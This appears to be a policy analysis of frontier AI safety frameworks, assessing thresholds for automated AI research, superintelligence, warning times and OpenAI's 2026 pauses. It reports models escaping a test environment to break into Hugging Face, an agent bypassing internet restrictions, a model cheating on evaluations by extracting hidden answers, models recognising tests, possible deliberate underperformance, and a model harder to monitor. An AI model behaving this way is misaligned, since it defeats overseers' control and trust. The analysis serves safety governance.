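| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, December 2025 | No | None for AI research | None for AI research |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, December 2025 | No | No | None for AI research |
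| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, December 2025 | No | No | None for AI research |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI | None on METR's list, December 2025 | – | – | – |

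## Do the frameworks cover superintelligence itself?

The highest thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set for AI research describe AI that could take over the research or greatly speed it up. None of the three companies has a higher AI research threshold for the systems that would come next.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't use the word "superintelligence". OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to a "superhuman" research scientist, which means superhuman in one profession. Google mentions "potentially superhuman AI systems" as a possible result of automated research, but doesn't give them their own level. The closest thing to a superintelligence threshold is the top loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It covers models that outperform the best experts on most complex projects, but only if people can no longer monitor them reliably.

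A developer could reply that it doesn't need another level, because the top one has no upper limit. A superintelligent AI researcher would still be Critical under OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI would have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic's recommendation that developers make a strong argument against catastrophe also applies however capable the model is. Both standards describe a result, so they should remain useful for longer than a list of controls.

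The weakness appears after the first approval. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, finds that Heron can automate its research, spends four months on safeguards and approves it for use. Heron designs a better model, which designs a better one, and so on for five generations. The fifth model might understand its overseers far better than they understand it, but it would be in the same category as Heron. Larkfield would therefore have no threshold for detecting that the safeguards built for Heron were now too weak.

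General rules on retesting fill some of this gap. Before releasing a new version of a model, Google asks whether the model has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. That is the right question, but Google ties it to external deployment, and a developer might never release the five generations. A better rule would make every approval expire after one generation, or after a set gain on a capability index, so the developer would have to make its case again.

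Google DeepMind's researchers state the limits of their plans more explicitly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers leave the new risks of superintelligence to future research because nobody knows yet what abilities it would have. They think people could oversee a system moderately more capable than themselves with help from AI, but that this might not work for a superintelligence.

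### The assumption of gradual progress

Leaving superintelligence for later makes sense only if developers will have time to deal with it then. Shah and colleagues rely on an assumption they call approximate continuity: general AI abilities won't make large, sudden jumps as long as the inputs (computing power, data and research effort) grow gradually. To get from there to the conclusion that developers can adjust their safeguards along the way, the argument needs four premises:

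1. AI's general abilities rise smoothly as the inputs grow.
2. A developer that tests its models often enough will therefore see dangerous abilities coming.
3. The time between the warning and the danger is long enough to build safeguards.
4. If the safeguards are late, the developer will wait for them.

A fast transition would break the premise that there is enough time, even if abilities rose exactly as smoothly as Shah and colleagues expect.

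The evidence for smooth progress is fairly good. Shah and colleagues cite Owen, who predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average score over 17 tasks to within one point. Individual tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from guessing to over 90% accuracy, and the two they describe involved roughly ten times more computing power.

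An error of 20 points is still large. Heron's first score was 22 points below Larkfield's threshold, so a forecast that was off by 20 could give almost no warning. The evidence also comes from a period when people did almost all the research.

Progress can be smooth in its inputs and abrupt on the calendar because research effort is one of the inputs. When AI does the research, a better model supplies more effort each month, and the developer moves along the same curve faster. Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which effective compute grows 9-fold, shows how much faster. Suppose that every 4-fold gain brings one noticeable step in ability:

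| Pace of progress | Time for one step | Steps in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.6 months | 0.8 |
| Twice as fast | 3.8 months | 1.6 |
| Five times as fast | 1.5 months | 4 |
| Ten times as fast | 23 days | 8 |

The steps are all the same size, so a graph of ability against effective compute would look identical in every row. But Anthropic allows up to six months between Risk Reports, and at ten times the normal pace its models would take eight steps in that time. Even the 30 days Anthropic has to report on a riskier internal model would be longer than one step.

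Anthropic used to have a rule that suited a fast transition better. From October 2024, it aimed to reassess its models after every 4-fold gain in effective compute, or after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run. The tests would have become more frequent as progress sped up. However, Anthropic had just lengthened the interval for those later improvements from three months to six, because frequent testing left its teams too little time to be thorough or to improve the tests. If three months was too short, 23 days would be far too short without a great deal of automation.

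### Could safety research speed up too?

Shah and colleagues expected this objection. They find a runaway feedback loop plausible and don't assume any limit on how much progress can happen in a month. They propose using AI to speed up safety research as well. If safety research became ten times faster too, a step in AI progress that took 23 days could get as much safety research as one that used to take 7.6 months.

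Shah and colleagues expect AI to accelerate capabilities research and safety research at roughly similar rates for the foreseeable future, because the two share many tasks, such as setting up experiments and building datasets. They find it hard to predict which would benefit more in the longer term. If capabilities research pulled ahead, developers might have to invest more in automating safety research, but Shah and colleagues leave how to do this for later.

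This answer depends on having AI that people can trust with the research. Shah and colleagues call the process bootstrapping, in which an aligned model helps to align its more capable successor, which helps to align the next. Their first line of defence against misalignment is to train the model to be aligned, and their second is to use monitoring and restricted access to prevent severe harm if the training fails.

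Bootstrapping requires successful alignment training. Close monitoring might stop a misaligned model from stealing its own weights, but it wouldn't make the model try its best to align a successor. Overseers might also fail to notice sabotage, because the research would be new and hard to check. Google's safety cases could in principle rest largely on monitoring. Such a case might justify using a model for routine coding, but it would be a poor reason to expect safety research to keep up.

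OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also depend on the continuity assumption, though they state it less plainly. In August 2026, OpenAI described its framework as a guide to identifying progress and planning what to do "as those capabilities emerge". Its High threshold for self-improvement is meant to mark a stage at which preparations for Critical are well advanced. That helps only if there is enough time between High and Critical to finish them.

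OpenAI's experience with rating cyberattack capability is not encouraging. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, then announced that it could no longer rule out Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI disclosed this promptly, but if the same thing happened with self-improvement, it would have to halt development at once or already have its safeguards worked out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised more generally to "learn quickly and course correct", according to TechRadar, but that requires mistakes to become visible while there is still time to correct them.

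Anthropic writes that it can't yet be highly specific about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary, but it hopes to become more specific over time. Google may likewise choose particular safeguards only once a model reaches the relevant level. Waiting is sensible at the normal pace, because Google will know more by then, but at ten times that pace the next model would be only about three weeks away when Google made its choice.

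### What the companies say outside their frameworks

The companies discuss superintelligence much more openly outside their frameworks. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft set up a team in late 2025 to pursue "humanist superintelligence", and that Meta had already renamed its AI research arm to emphasise superintelligence. Yet Meta's framework at the time had no threshold even for automated AI research.

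OpenAI has discussed the subject publicly for longer. In May 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for such systems, but admitted that they didn't know how to design a mechanism for this.

OpenAI announced its most concrete plan for superintelligence that July, when it founded a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team intended to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024,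 and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI kept the idea after the Superalignment team ended. One of the goals in its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment and find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. But the Superalignment team wanted an automated researcher specifically for alignment, and one that does AI research in general could also speed up the progress that alignment research has to keep up with.

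OpenAI added in the same post that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That sentence would be a strong rule if it were in OpenAI's framework, but it accompanied a proposal for international technical standards instead. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI doesn't intend the standards as a system of licensing, compulsory testing before release or model approval, and each government would decide whether to adopt them.

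Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in their statement for OpenAI on 30 November 2026. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed a series of capability thresholds, with developers required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

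This proposal addresses a gap in the frameworks. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Under the proposal, a developer could therefore have to stop development even if its AI passed every test for misalignment. OpenAI's Critical threshold, by contrast, lets development resume once the company has specified its safeguards.

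But the statement doesn't specify how far AI may exceed people, and Altman and Brockman don't say who would set or enforce the limit. They call this a question "that society must answer". They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to this. The priority is clear, but there is no agreed test for losing control, so OpenAI could sincerely believe it was keeping the promise while its critics believed it was breaking it.

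The statement therefore binds nobody, including OpenAI. If OpenAI added even a provisional limit to its Frontier Governance Framework, which California law requires it to follow, the limit would have some legal force, at least until the next revision. It might also influence other developers, since GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks voluntary commitments may not be enough and that the frameworks could eventually have to become mandatory standards.

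### Would rules for superintelligence be guesswork?

The best defence of the frameworks is that nobody can write good rules for systems nobody has seen. Anthropic has guessed wrong about much weaker ones. It originally planned to require stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and operate independently. By October 2024 it had concluded that reaching the threshold it had chosen for this ability didn't justify those safeguards, and it made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. It later found that specific lists of controls for future levels were too rigid. Shah and colleagues add that safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how an ability will arise. Detailed rules for superintelligence could also give false confidence if they prepared a developer for the wrong danger.

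Stopping by default needs much less foresight. Larkfield could promise not to train anything more capable than Heron until an outside reviewer agreed that Larkfield could control it. It wouldn't have to predict today what evidence would persuade the reviewer. OpenAI's halt at Critical already works this way, because OpenAI adopted it before knowing what the safeguards would be.

Anthropic's first policy included a way to extend such a default to more capable models. The company committed to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, and to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It therefore only had to stay one level ahead, without describing superintelligence in advance. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests, because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat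 groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. Each change had a reasonable argument behind it, but together they removed the mechanism that would have extended the policy beyond automated research.

To plan for stopping, a developer still has to decide what triggers the halt, which work it covers and what would end it. Competition is the greater difficulty. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the ones with the weakest protections will set the pace. OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases gives it similar room to continue, and Fortune (2025) reported that the exception could extend even to a model with "critical risk". Competition is a serious argument against stopping alone, but the argument doesn't depend on how little anyone knows about superintelligence. A developer could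 address it by promising to stop if its main rivals accept the same rule.

Anthropic has made a limited promise of this kind. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its work until it at least matches their protections. It will also delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In a close race it might have neither kind of evidence, and in that case the policy wouldn't require it to delay. A clear leader in a fast transition would have more time to be careful, since at ten times the normal pace a three-month lead equals about four steps in ability.

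## Would the warning come in time?

If AI research sped up to twice its normal pace, the developers' current tests and reviews would probably still give a useful warning, though a late one. At five or ten times the normal pace, several years' worth of progress could happen before anyone had to act.

### OpenAI's lagging indicator

OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up that lasts "several months". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, argues that this is far too late. The critic takes "several months" to mean six and estimates that AI would make about three years' worth of progress before OpenAI had to halt.

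The critic's arithmetic is roughly right. Six months at five times the old pace is 30 months' worth of progress, or about six and a half generations at OpenAI's 2024 rate. The critic assumes that the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold. If it instead rose evenly over the year before, it would average three times normal that year and add another 36 months' worth. OpenAI's models would then advance by five and a half years' worth in 18 months. But if "several months" means three, only 15 months' worth of progress would happen during the waiting period itself.

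During this time, OpenAI would see its model generations getting shorter. It has promised to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, but the halt would come late.

The best reply to the critic is that OpenAI's leading indicator may apply first. It has no waiting period, so OpenAI would have to halt as soon as it had a superhuman research scientist. A halt at that point could prevent most of a fast transition, because a model that OpenAI has only just trained hasn't sped anything up yet. The critic therefore goes too far in dismissing this indicator on the grounds that a model that does AI research better than the best people is already too dangerous to count as an early warning. The critic has a stronger objection, which is that OpenAI gives no benchmark for recognising such a model. If its staff disagreed about whether they had one, OpenAI could carry on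 until the lagging indicator was met.

The lagging indicator is hard to measure too, because OpenAI has no unit for a "generational improvement". For comparison, Epoch AI's estimate of how long pretraining algorithms take to double in efficiency has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. If OpenAI measured both its 2024 pace and its current pace that imprecisely, an estimated fivefold speed-up would be compatible with a true speed-up of roughly 2 to 11 times. OpenAI could then be confident that its research had sped up a lot, but not that it had crossed the fivefold threshold. The critic, who cites Epoch AI's estimate, therefore overstates the problem by saying that a fivefold speed-up "might already be inside our measurement uncertainty".

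Finally, the critic objects that OpenAI judges all this alone. The system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cyber, but none for self-improvement. In June, however, METR (2026) gave an outside opinion that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet the Critical threshold. METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, because its own measurement of the model had failed. It also warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

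### How much can happen between reviews?

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so it should give an earlier warning than a fivefold speed-up. But Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports only every three to six months, and the faster research goes, the more a fixed interval lets through:

| Pace of research | Progress in 3 months | Progress in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months' worth | 6 months' worth |
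| Twice as fast | 6 months' worth | 12 months' worth |
| Five times as fast | 15 months' worth | 30 months' worth |
| Ten times as fast | 30 months' worth | 60 months' worth |

These figures are for the worst case, in which a model crosses the threshold just after a report. On average the wait would be half as long. Anthropic also has a 30-day deadline for reporting a significant increase in risk between reports, but the deadline applies only once it has found the increase.

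Writing and checking a report also takes time. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If AI progress were twice as fast as normal, those 16 weeks would bring more than seven months' worth of progress at the normal pace, and if it were ten times as fast, about three years' worth.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. So when METR published its view that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, Anthropic already had at least two newer ones.

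### Time-horizon tests

METR's time-horizon tests are an obvious candidate for an earlier warning, because they measure how much work a model can do without help. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's difficulty by how long they need. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

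METR has few tasks left that are hard enough to test the best models. In January 2026 it expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. The Decoder reports that only five are meant to take 16 hours or more. The next month, METR called the expanded set "nearly saturated", and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model's horizon in that range depends on its results on only a few tasks.

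METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly a measurement can go wrong. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
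| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. A developer that had promised to halt at a time horizon of 40 hours could have used them to justify either stopping or continuing. The LessWrong critic's proposal to halt at a much longer time horizon would need better tests.

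Errors in the recorded task lengths matter less. In March, METR estimated that correcting them might cut the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, although it couldn't rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%. When horizons double every four months, a 30% cut equals about two months of progress and a 60% cut just over five. A developer could allow for such errors by setting its threshold lower.

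Also, a faster-growing time horizon may not mean faster progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This should affect current models less, because their horizons are well above 30 minutes, where the relationship between task length and difficulty is much steadier.

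METR has since made its tests harder. It titled its November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

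Open-ended tasks are better evidence about full automation, which includes deciding what research is worth doing, but they are less suited to a quick warning if people have to score them. Even before the update, one evaluation usually took METR at least one to two weeks. At ten times the normal pace, two weeks would bring nearly five months' worth of progress.

Ramez Naam expects the opposite error, an alarm that comes too early. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests suggest. The 80% time horizon of OpenAI's models also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work. If Naam is right, a threshold based on time horizons could make a developer stop years before its models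 could run a research programme. An early alarm is safer than a late one, but a developer that has stopped for false alarms may ignore the next one.

### Models that recognise tests

A test also gives a misleading result if the model knows it is a test and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the interaction's purpose was to get something done or to assess the model.

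They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families. The largest rise was Anthropic's, from 0.76 to 0.89, but part of it may reflect model size, because the oldest Anthropic model compared was small and the newest was large.

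These scores don't show that models act on what they notice. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. But it also cites a case in which an outside evaluator refused to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

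The main worry with a threshold on AI research is that a model will deliberately score below it. Measuring real work helps, because a model that held back only during tests would still speed up the company's research. If it held back all the time, it couldn't cause a fast transition. A developer should distrust its tests if a model scores as mediocre while the developer's research is accelerating for no other obvious reason.

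Good behaviour is harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught it. A later model that misbehaved much less might be better aligned, or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't show which is true, because finding out takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Is AI causing the speed-up?

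OpenAI's lagging indicator and Anthropic's threshold both depend partly on whether AI caused the faster progress. A developer could therefore know exactly how fast it was progressing and still not know whether it had crossed the threshold.

Suppose OpenAI found that it was progressing six times as fast as in 2024. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress five times as fast, which meets the indicator. If AI caused 60%, it would have made progress only four times as fast, which doesn't meet it. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the increase at Anthropic, but was very unsure of that figure. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises part of METR's reasoning, which is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Because this argument works by ruling out alternatives,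 it depends on how complete METR's list of them is.

The cause of the acceleration matters for predicting whether it will continue, but much less for whether the safeguards will be ready, since they will be late if progress runs at six times the normal pace, whatever the reason. Developers could sensibly leave the cause out of their early warnings and consider it when deciding how long to halt.

Staff surveys are a poor substitute for measuring the pace. In October, Anthropic's employees estimated a twelvefold productivity gain, far above the speed-up the company measured. The Indian Express reports that this was also double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that researchers at frontier companies have an incentive to emphasise how much AI contributes. The answers could still be useful as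 a trend. If the same people answered the same question every month, a sudden doubling would be worth investigating even if the absolute numbers weren't credible.

### Models that outsiders haven't seen

A test at release can miss the whole period in which a model is speeding up research. The oldest of the three unreleased models that METR studied at Anthropic finished training in July and was still unreleased on 5 November. A developer that waited until release, as Google's framework allows, could have used such a model in research for more than three months before fully assessing it.

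Waiting for releases also distorts the trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, as summarised in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. METR assessed each company rather than a particular model. The pilot was about misalignment, but the same approach would suit a fast transition.

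### How to get an earlier warning

The simplest improvement is a safety margin, a gap between the warning level and the threshold that is wide enough to leave time for a response. Suppose the models of Larkfield, the invented company, gain one point a month on a capability index. Testing takes one month and building the next safeguards takes three, so Larkfield needs a margin of four points. At twice the normal pace it needs eight points, and at five times it needs twenty. If Larkfield kept the margin at four points while its research sped up fivefold, its models would cross the margin in about 24 days, before testing was over. It should therefore define the margin in months and recalculate the equivalent number of points after every model.

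If a threshold is a pace, as Anthropic's is, the warning level could be a slower pace. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September, so a warning level of 1.5 times would have applied then, before the company announced in November that it had met the full threshold.

The standard of proof matters as much as the threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A developer would do nothing if it required the whole interval, or even just the central estimate, to be above 2. A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out a doubling would already have started. This last rule would cause false alarms, so it suits less disruptive responses, such as more frequent testing and early work on safeguards, better than a halt.

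Developers could also measure the pace directly and continuously. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers quantify how quickly algorithms are improving, run controlled trials of how much AI agents help employees, and track how fast scores rise on tests of dangerous capabilities. For governments, they suggest continuous evaluation of the models companies use internally. They deliberately don't choose one metric for rapid self-improvement, because predicting it takes several kinds of evidence that are hard to specify in advance. That is a fair point about prediction, but a company that wants to commit to acting on a number still needs to choose that number in advance.

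*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. One is how much less computing power a developer needs than a year earlier to reach the same performance. Others include how the developer divides its computing power between activities, how its researchers spend their time and which actions its AI may take without approval. A developer could collect many of these from its ordinary records, without running a test that the model could recognise. The metrics have to be read together, because more automation doesn't always mean faster progress.

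Even continuous measurement takes time to detect a change. Suppose each of Larkfield's index scores could be off by two points either way, so the gain between two models could be off by nearly three. Its models normally gain one point a month. If the pace doubled, they would gain two points in the first month, and Larkfield couldn't tell the difference. After three months they would have gained six points instead of three, which is just enough to detect. At five times the normal pace, Larkfield would notice within a month, because its models would have gained five points instead of one. In both cases, its models would have made about five or six months' worth of normal progress before it noticed, far less than the 30 months' worth that OpenAI's lagging indicator could let through.

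Testing a new model before internal use could save some of that time. A developer can't measure how the model changes the pace of its research until people have used it, but a small trial can give an early indication. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Larkfield could give a new model to a random half of its research teams for two weeks, under close monitoring, before anyone else used it. The trial wouldn't show how much the whole company would speed up, since a faster team may end up waiting for chips. But if the teams with the model finished three times as many experiments as the others, Larkfield would have good reason to check its safeguards before going further.

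A developer also has to decide what it will do when a metric gets too high. Anthropic already publishes figures on its engineers' productivity, the role of AI in its development work and people's ability to oversee AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic hasn't proposed levels at which these metrics would trigger limits.

No test could give enough warning for the slowest safeguards. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of them would take more than two years to prepare. If research moved at five times the normal pace, even a two-year safeguard would require Larkfield to foresee the danger ten years' worth of normal progress in advance. Larkfield would have to build such safeguards before its research sped up, or stop development until they were ready.

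## Have the commitments held under pressure?

No developer has yet announced that it reached an AI research threshold requiring it to halt. The nearest test is OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which has almost the same halt clause as its threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026, but only one of the stops clearly resulted from its framework. Most of the others followed security failures or a model's bad behaviour.

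### How Astra reached Critical

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI rated High, the level below. The rating soon led to a dispute (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment, and critics claimed that it had skipped them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only to models that can also operate independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't been shown to do. The critics seem to have the better reading, because the framework mentions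 long-range autonomy when it describes the risk but not when it lists the required safeguards.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Several safety experts told Nolan that OpenAI's models now appeared to be Critical. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that a plain reading of the definition covered the break-in. But he pointed out that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the models had met that condition. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

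Two weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which had no part in the break-in. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model on 3 September, with access to its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. Neither announcement settled whether the unreleased model from July had already been Critical.

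OpenAI stopped or held back work several times during these months:

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in its research clusters running code or using tools with possible internet access | The Hugging Face break-in |
| July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The break-in and rapid progress in its research |
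| From 7 August | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls | Astra might be Critical |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements for training |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, for 11 days | An agent got around its internet restrictions |
| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in internal tests |

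### Did the framework drive these decisions?

The framework doesn't explain the first stops, which began before OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical. The Hugging Face break-in was probably the main reason, because OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden the systems it trains models on. It had earlier told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

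The decision on 7 August is the best evidence that the framework works. OpenAI compared its test results with its written definition of Critical, disclosed its conclusion the next day, and paused some work before it was certain. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. Without the definition, OpenAI could have treated the same results as a reason to test for a few more weeks.

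OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra, however. It kept many jobs on hold but let training and evaluation continue wherever they met its stricter controls. This complies with the halt clause if those controls counted as the Critical standard that OpenAI has to specify before development resumes. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical and hadn't done so, so it was deciding what the standard should be while already developing the model it would apply to.

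OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had described Critical on the older scale as "do not train further", but in practice OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and then launched the model.

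Those safeguards may have been good enough. In tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees use it, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. This makes Astra's good behaviour less reassuring, and OpenAI alone decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

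In August, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff were expected to pause an activity if it triggered one of the most serious monitoring alerts and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which left people unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the August rule applied, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

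OpenAI's response was much stronger than its initial reaction. It stopped training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports the stop lasted 11 days. OpenAI then built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That should fix the delay between an order and its effect, but not people's hesitation to give the order.

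OpenAI stopped work in September when an assumption in its safety case, that the model couldn't reach the live internet, turned out to be false. The same method could work for self-improvement. OpenAI could write a safety case that assumes each generation of models will take at least four months, then stop if one takes two. It wouldn't first have to decide whether the model was a "superhuman" researcher.

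GPT-6.1 Astra is another case in which behaviour mattered more than a capability threshold. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This is encouraging, because OpenAI gave up a product launch even though no capability threshold required it to. But holding back a release doesn't stop employees from using a model for research.

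### Would OpenAI stop for self-improvement?

The cyber case is only partly reassuring about a fast transition. A break-in at another company is hard to ignore because the victim can complain in public. If AI doubled the speed of OpenAI's research, employees would mostly notice that projects were finishing early. Nothing would have gone wrong yet, so an event like the one that prompted OpenAI's first stops might never happen. A decision to stop would then depend more on the framework's thresholds for AI-accelerated research, which are harder to measure than the ones for cyber.

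Partial pauses are also less suitable for self-improvement risks than for cyber risks. Keeping a model that is good at hacking in a well-isolated environment removes much of the danger while tests continue, but a model that is good at AI research could still run useful experiments and design its successor there. OpenAI kept smaller-scale training going in August, which was reasonable for cyber. If it did the same after reaching the Critical threshold for self-improvement, it might stop the largest training run while research that would improve the next one continued.

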